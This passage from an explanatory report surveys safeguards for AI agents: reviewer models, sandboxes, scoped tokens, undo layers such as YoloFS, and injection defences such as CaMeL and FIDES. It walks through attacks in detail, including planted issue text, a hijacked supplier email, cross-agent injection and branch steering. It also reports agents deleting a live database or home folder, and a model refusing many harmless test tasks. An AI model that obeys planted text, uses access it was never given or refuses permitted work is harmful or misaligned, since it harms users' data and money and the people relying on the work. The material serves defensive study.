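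Users of Claude Code can state such rules in several places. The reviewer reads `CLAUDE.md`, the project's file of standing instructions, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the reviewer. A company can also list its trusted servers, protected systems and forbidden actions in plain English. The reviewer ignores these lists if they are in the project's settings, because otherwise someone who planted a file in the project could grant the agent new permissions.

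Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer will enforce the limit until the user lifts it or the harness drops the message while condensing a long session.

These methods work only for rules that someone thinks of in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should ask when the scope is unclear, though they did not measure how often this would interrupt the user. Auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which reduces interruptions but also removes an opportunity for the user to supply the missing rule.

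### The argument that people are indispensable

Wang and colleagues, a team at UCLA, argue that no reviewer model can replace people in these decisions. They give five reasons:

1. A reviewer compares actions with the user's request, but requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" does not settle which files the agent may change.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, and even a perfect model could not work it out.
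3. An attacker who can fool the agent with planted text may be able to fool the reviewer in the same way.
4. A direct instruction is more reliable than an inference. Software can check every file access against the rule "only read files in this project", whereas a model has to guess whether reading some other file is relevant to the task.
5. Companies that build agents have all kept people involved.

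The fifth reason is based on their survey of 21 production systems, completed in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. None used intent anchoring, the paper's term for software that automatically checks the agent's actions against the user's request.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with products launched the same spring. Anthropic had described auto mode in March, with a reviewer that decides whether the user's request covers each action. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April, and it also considers what the user intended. Both Claude Code and Codex were among the 21 systems. The survey may have closed too early to include the new features, or it may have excluded them because they work alongside rules that users write. In either case, the count of zero no longer describes the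 industry. OpenClaw, another system in the survey, now has a reviewer that consults a person only when it cannot safely approve an action (OpenClaw's documentation). Snowflake has added a reviewer to its coding agent, with a warning that it "isn't a security boundary".

The argument from missing information has held up much better. Wang and colleagues argued that a more capable model would still lack any fact the user never gave it. They were answering an objection they expected from critics, that models will soon be good enough to work alone. The November study supports their argument, since most out-of-scope actions broke unstated rules and stronger reviewers did not solve the problem.

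The concern about attacks is also valid. Hiding tool results from the reviewer model removes the most direct way to attack it, but an attacker or a hijacked agent can still mislead it. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

Critics might also reply that people cannot keep up with the number of decisions. Wang and colleagues agree that current approval prompts work badly, but they want to improve the prompts rather than remove people from the process. They point to browser security warnings, which most users ignored until researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

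People approved many plainly dangerous commands in the experiments with planted commands, which suggests that better wording alone would not be enough. However, people can contribute their knowledge without approving every action. Only the user knows whose files the agent may delete, but once the user has stated the rule, a model can apply it hundreds of times, while a person's attention would lapse. Along these lines, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could draft policies for the user to edit, or find the ambiguities in a request and ask about them before work begins.

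### How the defaults changed during 2026

Most people keep the settings a product comes with, so the default decides how many of them use a reviewer model. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, who had to switch it on (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Within about seven months, it had become the normal way to start:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
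|---|---|
| March | Anthropic introduces auto mode as an option |
| Late April | OpenAI introduces Auto-review as an option |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans |

Recent versions of Claude Code also start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode for business customers and those who reach Claude through other cloud providers. They start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law, and when they run from a script with no user present. Anyone who has chosen another default keeps it.

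As of September 2026, OpenAI had not followed. It still recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of its desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. One possible reason is that Codex users have less to gain. If about 93% of actions already run inside the sandbox without a prompt, as in OpenAI's snapshot, changing the reviewer affects only the remaining 7%.

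Some experienced users of auto mode still keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses it for all coding but personally checks each comment Claude writes on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call manually.

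## Limiting and undoing the damage of a wrong action

Approval gates and reviewer models help only when a person or a model recognises a bad action. Developers can limit the damage from bad actions that go unnoticed by restricting what the agent can reach and making its changes reversible. Both measures also reduce the number of approvals needed, because the agent can act without asking when the worst possible damage is easy to repair.

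### What a sandbox blocks

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox as the boundary that lets Codex act autonomously without unrestricted access to the computer. The operating system enforces this boundary on every program that a command starts. The sandbox therefore also stops the alternatives to `rm` that a text rule misses, because they too can delete a file only through the operating system.

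On a user's own computer, Codex has these defaults and options:

- **Files:** Besides the project folder, Codex can write to temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The project's `.codex` folder, which can hold Codex's settings, stays read-only, like the git history.
- **Network:** Commands have no network access. Web search works separately and by default returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to text planted on live pages.
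- **Credentials:** Codex can withhold environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start, if their names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN (OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*). This filter would miss a password in a variable called `DATABASE_URL`.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

The command that wiped a user's Mac included `~/`, the home folder. In Codex's default sandbox, the same command couldn't delete the user's documents and photos. It would still delete most of the project, because the project is normally inside the home folder and the agent is allowed to write to the project's files. The git history would survive, so the programmer could recover the files that git tracks.

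### When a command needs something outside

Suppose the agent needs to add a software package with `npm install`. UT Austin's *Agent permissions* warns students that installs fail with Codex's network setting at its default. The usual sequence is:

1. Codex runs the command in the sandbox, and the download fails.
2. Codex asks for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.
3. The user or the reviewer model allows or refuses the request.
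4. If the answer is yes, the command runs again without the sandbox's limits.

The last step may grant far more than the task needs. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, and outside the sandbox such a script can read the user's login keys and send them anywhere. It is safer to keep the command inside and open one network address. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature for this, called a permission profile:

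```toml
default_permissions = "web-app"

[permissions.web-app]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.web-app.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.web-app.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.web-app.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

This profile starts from the normal project limits, hides the `.env` file where many projects keep passwords, and lets commands contact only the site that hosts npm packages. OpenAI similarly advises Auto-review users to adjust the boundary first if too many mundane actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

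A program can still leak data through an approved domain. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives `github.com` as an example of an overly broad domain, since a program could upload stolen data to an attacker's account there. Claude Code's network filter checks only the domain name a program requests and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

### Too strict for the work, too loose for the files

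In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, a sandbox did not fit the task. Sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Each failure led to another request to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated requests pushed users to turn it off.

Some programs, such as Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running Docker outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unprotected, though companies can set it to refuse instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the chosen limits.

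The same sandbox can leave valuable files exposed. The agent can delete anything it is allowed to write to, including the project itself. Reading is often less restricted than writing. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read the whole computer except certain denied folders. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost any file regardless of the user's settings. OpenAI's permission profiles now include rules that deny read access, so the warning may be out of date. A user can check with the `codex sandbox` command, for instance by trying to print a private key from inside the sandbox.

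Wide read access is most dangerous when the agent also has unrestricted network access. A hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if its network access isn't limited, or alter the system to give itself network access if its file access isn't limited. Anthropic therefore says an effective sandbox needs both file and network limits.

A harmful change can also take effect later, outside the sandbox. An agent can edit a build script in the project without exceeding its limits, but the programmer may later run that script with full access to the computer. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive.

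A larger sandbox reduces the number of approval requests but increases the damage one mistake can do. In the configuration it published in May 2026, OpenAI let its employees' agents write anywhere in a folder called `~/development`. If an employee keeps every project there, an agent working on one could delete the rest without asking.

### Least privilege for agents

A sandbox limits what commands can do on one computer. For databases, cloud services and email accounts, the agent's credentials set the limit. The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access its task requires.

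The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies this principle to agents. It describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker is acting under the agent's trusted identity.

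The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. If five agents share one token, an investigator cannot tell from the token which of them deleted a record, and cancelling the token stops all five. With separate tokens, the company can cut off one agent and leave the others working.

The agencies also prefer short-lived credentials to permanent ones and want access to end as soon as a sub-task does, according to *Joint agency AI guidance*, a summary of the document. Services should check permission at each request. In another of the agencies' examples, a support agent keeps relying on a permission check made when it started, and an attacker uses the outdated approval to reach customer accounts.

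Many tasks need no write access. At OpenAI, Codex may list and describe the programs on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers) and read their logs without asking, even outside the sandbox. An agent diagnosing a fault can do much of its work this way. If it decides to restart or delete something, it can request that access separately. Read access still carries some risk, since a log may contain a password or customer data.

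Companies usually keep production, the live system, separate from staging, but this protects production from an agent only if the agent's staging credentials don't also work in production. Abdelwahab notes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when a service treats them alike, whereas an agent may not know the difference or may misunderstand it.

### The same deletion with two tokens

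The PocketOS deletion shows how much the choice of token matters. Here is the agent's request with the account-wide token it used and with the narrowest kind Railway offers, which covers one environment within a project:

| | Token for the whole account | Token for staging only |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | Every project and environment | The staging copy of one project |
| Result of the request | Railway deletes the volume | Railway refuses, because the volume is in production |
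| Damage | The live customer database | None |
| Worst deletion still possible | Everything in the account | The test data in staging |

The agent makes the same mistake in both columns. The narrow token also changes whether approval is worth its cost. In the earlier example of deleting a live database, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of $500 per request. If the token gives access only to staging and rebuilding the test data costs $500, the same reviewer saves an average of 25 cents per request. Asking costs $1, so the harness should let the deletion run without approval.

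Giving an agent a narrow token limits the damage only if the agent cannot find a broader one. The PocketOS agent did find one, and The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder as saying that the company would never have stored that token if it had known what the token could do. Developers therefore also have to keep broader tokens out of the files the agent can read.

### Undoing an action instead of approving it

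If someone can undo an action, the review can happen afterwards. The cost then depends on whether anyone notices the error in time. Let n be the chance that someone does, R the cost of the repair, and p and L, as before, the chance of an error and the loss if it stands. The expected cost of acting first is:

p × (n × R + (1 − n) × L)

Take the earlier action with a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss, and suppose that undoing it costs $50:

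| Method | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| Act with no approval and no undo | $20.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches half the errors | $11.00 |
| Act, with an 80% chance of undoing an error in time | $4.40 |

With these numbers, undo is better than asking whenever people notice more than about 46% of the errors in time. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when users noticed the harm, users noticed immediately in 83% and later in 10%, though public reports probably overstate how often people notice.

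Developers can make actions reversible in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Git keeps past versions of the project's files | Misses ignored files and files outside the project |
| Disk snapshot | The whole disk returns to an earlier state | May also discard the user's own recent work |
| Staged change | The change waits until someone applies it | Someone has to read it first |
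| Draft | The agent writes a message and a person sends it | Needs a person for every message |
| Delay | The action takes effect later unless someone cancels it | Fails if nobody notices in time |
| Independent backup | A copy exists where the agent cannot reach it | Lacks anything newer than the copy |

OpenAI recommends that programmers using version control save all current work before handing a task to an agent, give the agent its own branch, and commit often. They can then go back one small step instead of losing a whole session's work.

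Delays have to cover every route to the same action. Railway's website had long held volume deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel, but its programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, deleted volumes at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the interface. Two days would probably have been enough time to cancel the agent's deletion, since the car rental companies found their bookings missing the next morning.

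A similar delay works less well for email. An agent's email tool could hold each message for ten minutes, but the user is unlikely to spot a mistake in that time unless they are already reading the outgoing mail. For an important message, a draft is safer because it isn't sent until the user decides to send it.

Backups need protection from the agent. Railway's interface deleted the PocketOS volume together with the records of its backups, so the customer saw none to restore. Railway's disaster backups survived at another site, and the company now also delays the deletion of customers' own backups. Codex applies the same principle on a smaller scale by keeping git history read-only.

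### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues combined several of these methods in YoloFS, a Linux filesystem they built for coding agents. A filesystem is the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. The name YoloFS refers to "YOLO mode", slang for running an agent with no approvals.

YoloFS is a layer between the agent and the real disk, and every command the agent runs has to go through it. Take the earlier example of an agent that builds a project with a malicious component:

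1. **The agent runs the build.** YoloFS does not ask for approval of the command.
2. **YoloFS stages the changes.** If the build rewrites a file, the new version goes into a separate store. If it deletes a file, YoloFS marks the file as absent in the agent's view. The originals stay on the disk.
3. **YoloFS holds sensitive accesses.** The component tries to read the user's login key. By default, YoloFS asks before a command reads the home folder, so it pauses the program and shows the user which file it wants. The user refuses. If nobody answers, YoloFS refuses too.
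4. **YoloFS takes a snapshot.** After the command, it lists for the agent every file that changed and every access that it blocked.
5. **The agent can go back.** If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.
6. **The user decides.** At the end, the user reviews the combined changes, then commits them to the real disk or discards them.

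The agent cannot commit changes, answer permission questions or edit the access rules. Each rule applies to a file or folder regardless of the command used to access it, so a user who protects a key does not have to think of every command that could read it.

YoloFS also covers files that git ignores. In the example of the old test artifacts, the deleted logs would remain on the disk until the programmer committed the deletion, even if there were no backup. YoloFS stores only the changed files and a list of the changes, so it doesn't need to copy the whole disk. In the researchers' tests, it read and wrote files about as fast as Linux's standard filesystem.

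### What the tests of YoloFS found

The researchers first gave agents 11 small projects, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and a tool for finding coding errors deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose code the agents could not see. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage.

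Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in one. Google's Gemini let it happen in nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, but Codex then asked the user for permission to run them outside it, with a prompt that did not reveal the hidden effects.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the test with the error-finding tool, it saw that two files were missing, remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool", and undid the change. It did about as well with compiled programs as with readable scripts (two of three each), presumably because it could see the effects of both.

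In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new location and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of deployment. The other two scripts replaced configuration files, and the agent judged the new contents to be correct. All of these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

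Eleven tasks are too few to establish a precise rate of self-correction. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. In a speed test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, which left more than 100,000 files to commit. One wrong deletion would be much harder to find in a list that long.

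A second test measured interruptions on 112 simple tasks, such as copying a file or deleting a folder:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved interruptions compared with Claude Code alone, at essentially the same success rate. It did no better than Codex, whose sandbox also lets the agent work freely inside the project, but unlike Codex, YoloFS lets the user undo what the agent does there.

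The count also leaves out the final review of the staged changes, because it includes only the moments when the agent could not continue without the user. The test program allowed every request it could, so the results do not show whether real users would refuse the right ones. The test used versions from early 2026, when Claude Code still asked a person about most shell commands. Auto mode has since removed many of those prompts.

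### What cannot be undone

YoloFS asks for permission before a command reads certain files because nobody can take back a leaked secret or a sent email. Reversing a payment to the wrong account may require the recipient or a bank to return the money, and either may refuse. YoloFS covers only files, so an agent that uses it can still send an email or make a payment.

Restoring data also does not undo what happened while it was missing, as the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS found. The longer an error goes uncorrected, the more people may have acted on it.

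Prior approval is hardest to replace for these actions. The six agencies recommend it where errors would do serious harm, "such as system resets, network egress [sending data out] or deletion of critical records" (Cybersecurity Dive). Preparation can make some of these actions reversible, as Railway's delay did for deletions. For the rest, a developer can withhold access from the agent or have a person approve each use.

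Staged changes become permanent once they are committed, so YoloFS does not prevent damage that nobody notices before then. People reviewing staged changes can tire just as they do with approval prompts, and they may give a long list of changes less attention than a single command. Zhong and colleagues did not test how often users would have caught the three changes that the agent accepted.

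## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

A hijacked agent can do irreversible harm, so some developers design agents on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool the model. They use ordinary software to keep that text from deciding what the agent does next.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the trifecta with a set of GitHub tools that could read public issues (untrusted content), open private projects (private data) and create pull requests (outside communication). Anyone could file an issue with instructions for the agent to copy private code into a pull request. Removing any one of the three abilities stops this attack, but outside communication is hard to block completely because data can also leave when an image is loaded from a web address or the user clicks a link.

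Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, because a hijacked agent can delete a database without sending data anywhere. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. Its examples each restrict a different property:

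| Agent | What it needs | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the customer's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment |
| Research assistant | Any website, including filling in forms | The browser holds no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Permission to change production systems | The agent reads only data from trusted authors |

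An agent can also change its properties partway through. It might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes and that a user may approve a warning without thinking. The experiments on approval suggest that the second weakness is serious, since the rule relies on supervision where an agent is most dangerous. The rule is also coarse. David C repeats an even stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent that followed it could do very little after opening a stranger's email. More elaborate designs avoid this limitation by dividing the agent into parts.

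### Planning in one model and reading in another

A plan-first agent chooses its steps from the user's request before it reads anything else. If the request is to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent can plan to read the file and then send the money. Instructions hidden in the file cannot add a step because the plan is already set when the agent reads them.

In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model makes the plan and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. If a web page contains an instruction to delete files, the quarantined model has no way to carry it out.

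The quarantined model's answer can still do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that has private notes and plans to answer an email. Text planted in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, and the agent sends the reply as planned. If the software marks the notes and any answer based on them as private, it can refuse to send the reply.

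### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines a fixed plan, two models and tracking of where each value came from. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation, which has five parts:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
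2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model does not see the results.
3. When the plan needs a fact from free text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns it in a fixed format such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. A value calculated from an email carries the email's tags.
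5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The privileged model has to write code that handles each tool's output before it sees any of that output. For their tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add the exact output format to every tool description.

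CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add an action to the plan. Unlike a trained model's resistance to injection, this guarantee holds however persuasive the text is.

### From a supplier's email to a payment

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent, "Pay the invoice in Northgate's latest email." The privileged model might write this plan:

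```python
supplier = get_supplier_record("Northgate")
email = get_latest_email(sender=supplier.email)
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the invoice details", email, Invoice)
send_money(
    recipient=supplier.account,
    amount=invoice.amount,
    reference=invoice.number,
)
```

The company could decide which values the email may supply:

| Value | Where it comes from | May the email supply it? |
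|---|---|---|
| The tools to call | The user's request | No |
| The account to pay | The company's supplier records | No |
| The amount | The email | Only if a person approves it |
| The invoice number | The email | Yes |

A policy for the payment tool enforces the middle two rows:

```python
def send_money_policy(args):
    if not is_trusted(args["recipient"]):
        return Denied("The account came from an untrusted source.")
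    if not is_trusted(args["amount"]):
        return Ask("The amount came from an email.")
    return Allowed()
```

Now suppose an attacker has broken into Northgate's mailbox. The email raises a $400 invoice to $4,000, gives new bank details and contains a hidden instruction to forward the bookkeeper's inbox.

The inbox stays private because the plan has no step that forwards it. The new bank details have no effect either, since the plan takes the account from the supplier records. If the privileged model had mistakenly written `invoice.account`, the policy would have denied the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows the same principle with an email address, which keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it.

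The false amount does reach the payment call, so the interpreter holds the call and shows the bookkeeper the figure. A bookkeeper who compares it with the purchase order will refuse. CaMeL's own policies only allow or deny, and `Ask` is added for this example. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with this option, in which the policy check can refer risky or ambiguous actions to a person.

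Without that option, the company would have to either trust the emailed amount or refuse it. One sample policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source, so it would always block this plan's payment. For routine invoices, a better plan would take the amount from the company's own purchase order and refer the payment to a person only when the emailed amount differs.

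Two weaknesses remain. The attacker can change the invoice number, which might make Northgate credit the payment to the wrong bill. Also, the supplier records are trustworthy only if nobody updates them from emails. If another agent does, an attacker can change the account there first.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that tracks data in a similar way. Its planner chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance.

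FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A summary of these two documents may therefore go to Ben or Carla, but not to Ana or Dev.

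When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable so that the planner's context stays trusted. Policies can then set different rules for different parts of an action, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but letting its text come from the web.

When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, FIDES can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer, for instance to yes or no. A choice among n options carries log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight actions carries three. Such answers are too small to hold a planted instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to see them. But an attacker can still cause a wrong answer, and a single yes or no can determine whether an agent makes a payment.

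This flexibility can greatly increase token use. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They measured a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which sends the planner the full history before every action.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, now an old model. The completion rates below are averages of the four areas:

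| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged. Policies stopped every remaining attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss by keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context. FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The banking tasks were difficult because many ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

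CaMeL's policies also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks on the same 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 of the other 48, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and in at least 17, a policy blocked a harmless request.

For stronger models, Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the best evidence. They changed AgentDojo so that a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents, and made 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement, with CaMeL's data policies switched off:

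| Model | Success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also took significantly longer than simple defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

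With the two strongest models, CaMeL completed about 13 fewer tasks in every 100, and the attacks it stopped had succeeded at most 1.5% of the time without it. That measured rate may understate the real risk, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would adapt them to the model. Refusals may also explain part of Fable 5's low rate, since it refused 52 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because it detected a security test. If the measured rate is the real risk, CaMeL looks like a poor exchange. It makes most sense where one successful attack would do serious harm, because its guarantee also covers untested attacks.

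### Text that crosses from one agent to another

All the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent relied on one agent trusting untrusted data that another agent had put into its instructions. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The lead agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the lead agent as its user, so it trusted the whole instruction, including a line planted in the database. It followed that line and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

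Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed between them. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped all the remaining attacks but lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points on average.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

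AgentDojo probably makes plan-first designs look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It introduced 60 longer tasks that all require such changes. In these tasks, the agent also encounters helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks.

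Coding tasks are often hard to plan in advance, because an agent fixing a fault cannot know which files it will need, and a missing software component can break a fixed plan. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both plans and policies during a task. A separate model could approve each revision based on a structured description of the change rather than the raw web page or file. This restores some flexibility, but untrusted text can again influence the plan, and the protection depends partly on a model's judgement.

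Foerster and colleagues kept the plan fixed but had it cover more situations in advance. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts (pass@5). The second figure is relevant only for tasks where failed attempts do no harm.

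### Wrong data inside an approved plan

An attacker who cannot add a step to an agent's plan may still be able to choose among the steps already in it. Many websites show cookie notices, so a browsing plan usually includes a branch for closing them. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The agent clicked it, as the plan allowed, and landed on a site the attacker had chosen.

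*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this branch steering and found that a trusted plan alone does not prevent it. Checking the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the fake notice but not others. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click at certain coordinates might close a notice or delete an account, whereas `send_money` always means the same thing.

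An email can also mislead the user more simply, by making the quarantined model return an empty or false summary. A user who relies on that summary may make a bad decision even if the agent takes no forbidden action.

The tracking can have gaps as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter, which this fragment illustrates:

```python
safe_to_pay = True
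if email_mentions_dispute:
    safe_to_pay = False
```

If the email doesn't mention a dispute, the second assignment never runs. `safe_to_pay` may then keep its trusted tag, even though the email's author determined its value by not mentioning a dispute.

A refusal can also reveal information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see a blocked message's arguments may learn the private data in them, but that seeing only the blocked tool's name is harmless.

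None of these designs corrects a privileged model that misinterprets the user's request. The model can write a harmful plan even when all its input is trusted, and the interpreter will run that plan unless a policy happens to forbid one of the steps.

### Who writes the policies and labels

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with data from them. The CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's four simulated settings cover 28 tools that change something, and a real company may use many more. Labels also involve guesswork. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have forwarded it.

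CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they don't naturally express a rule such as "get approval before any payment". The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the order of steps in the whole plan before any tool runs. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven deliberately faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen faults that CaMeL was not designed to find. Their method can check 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies in advance, and the rest depend on facts available only when the plan runs.

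In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found eight papers on trust labels, but none of the 21 products offered them to users. They think the main obstacle is that labels do not match how people think about data. A bookkeeper can say "pay only suppliers in our records", but would struggle to assign a trust level to every field of an email.

Completing fewer tasks is probably another obstacle, especially for coding agents, which constantly choose their next step from what they have just read. But software can assign many of the labels for users, much as the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger traces what went into a file. This is most practical for an agent with a narrow job, such as paying invoices, because a developer can write the rules once. A general coding agent would need rules for almost any command.
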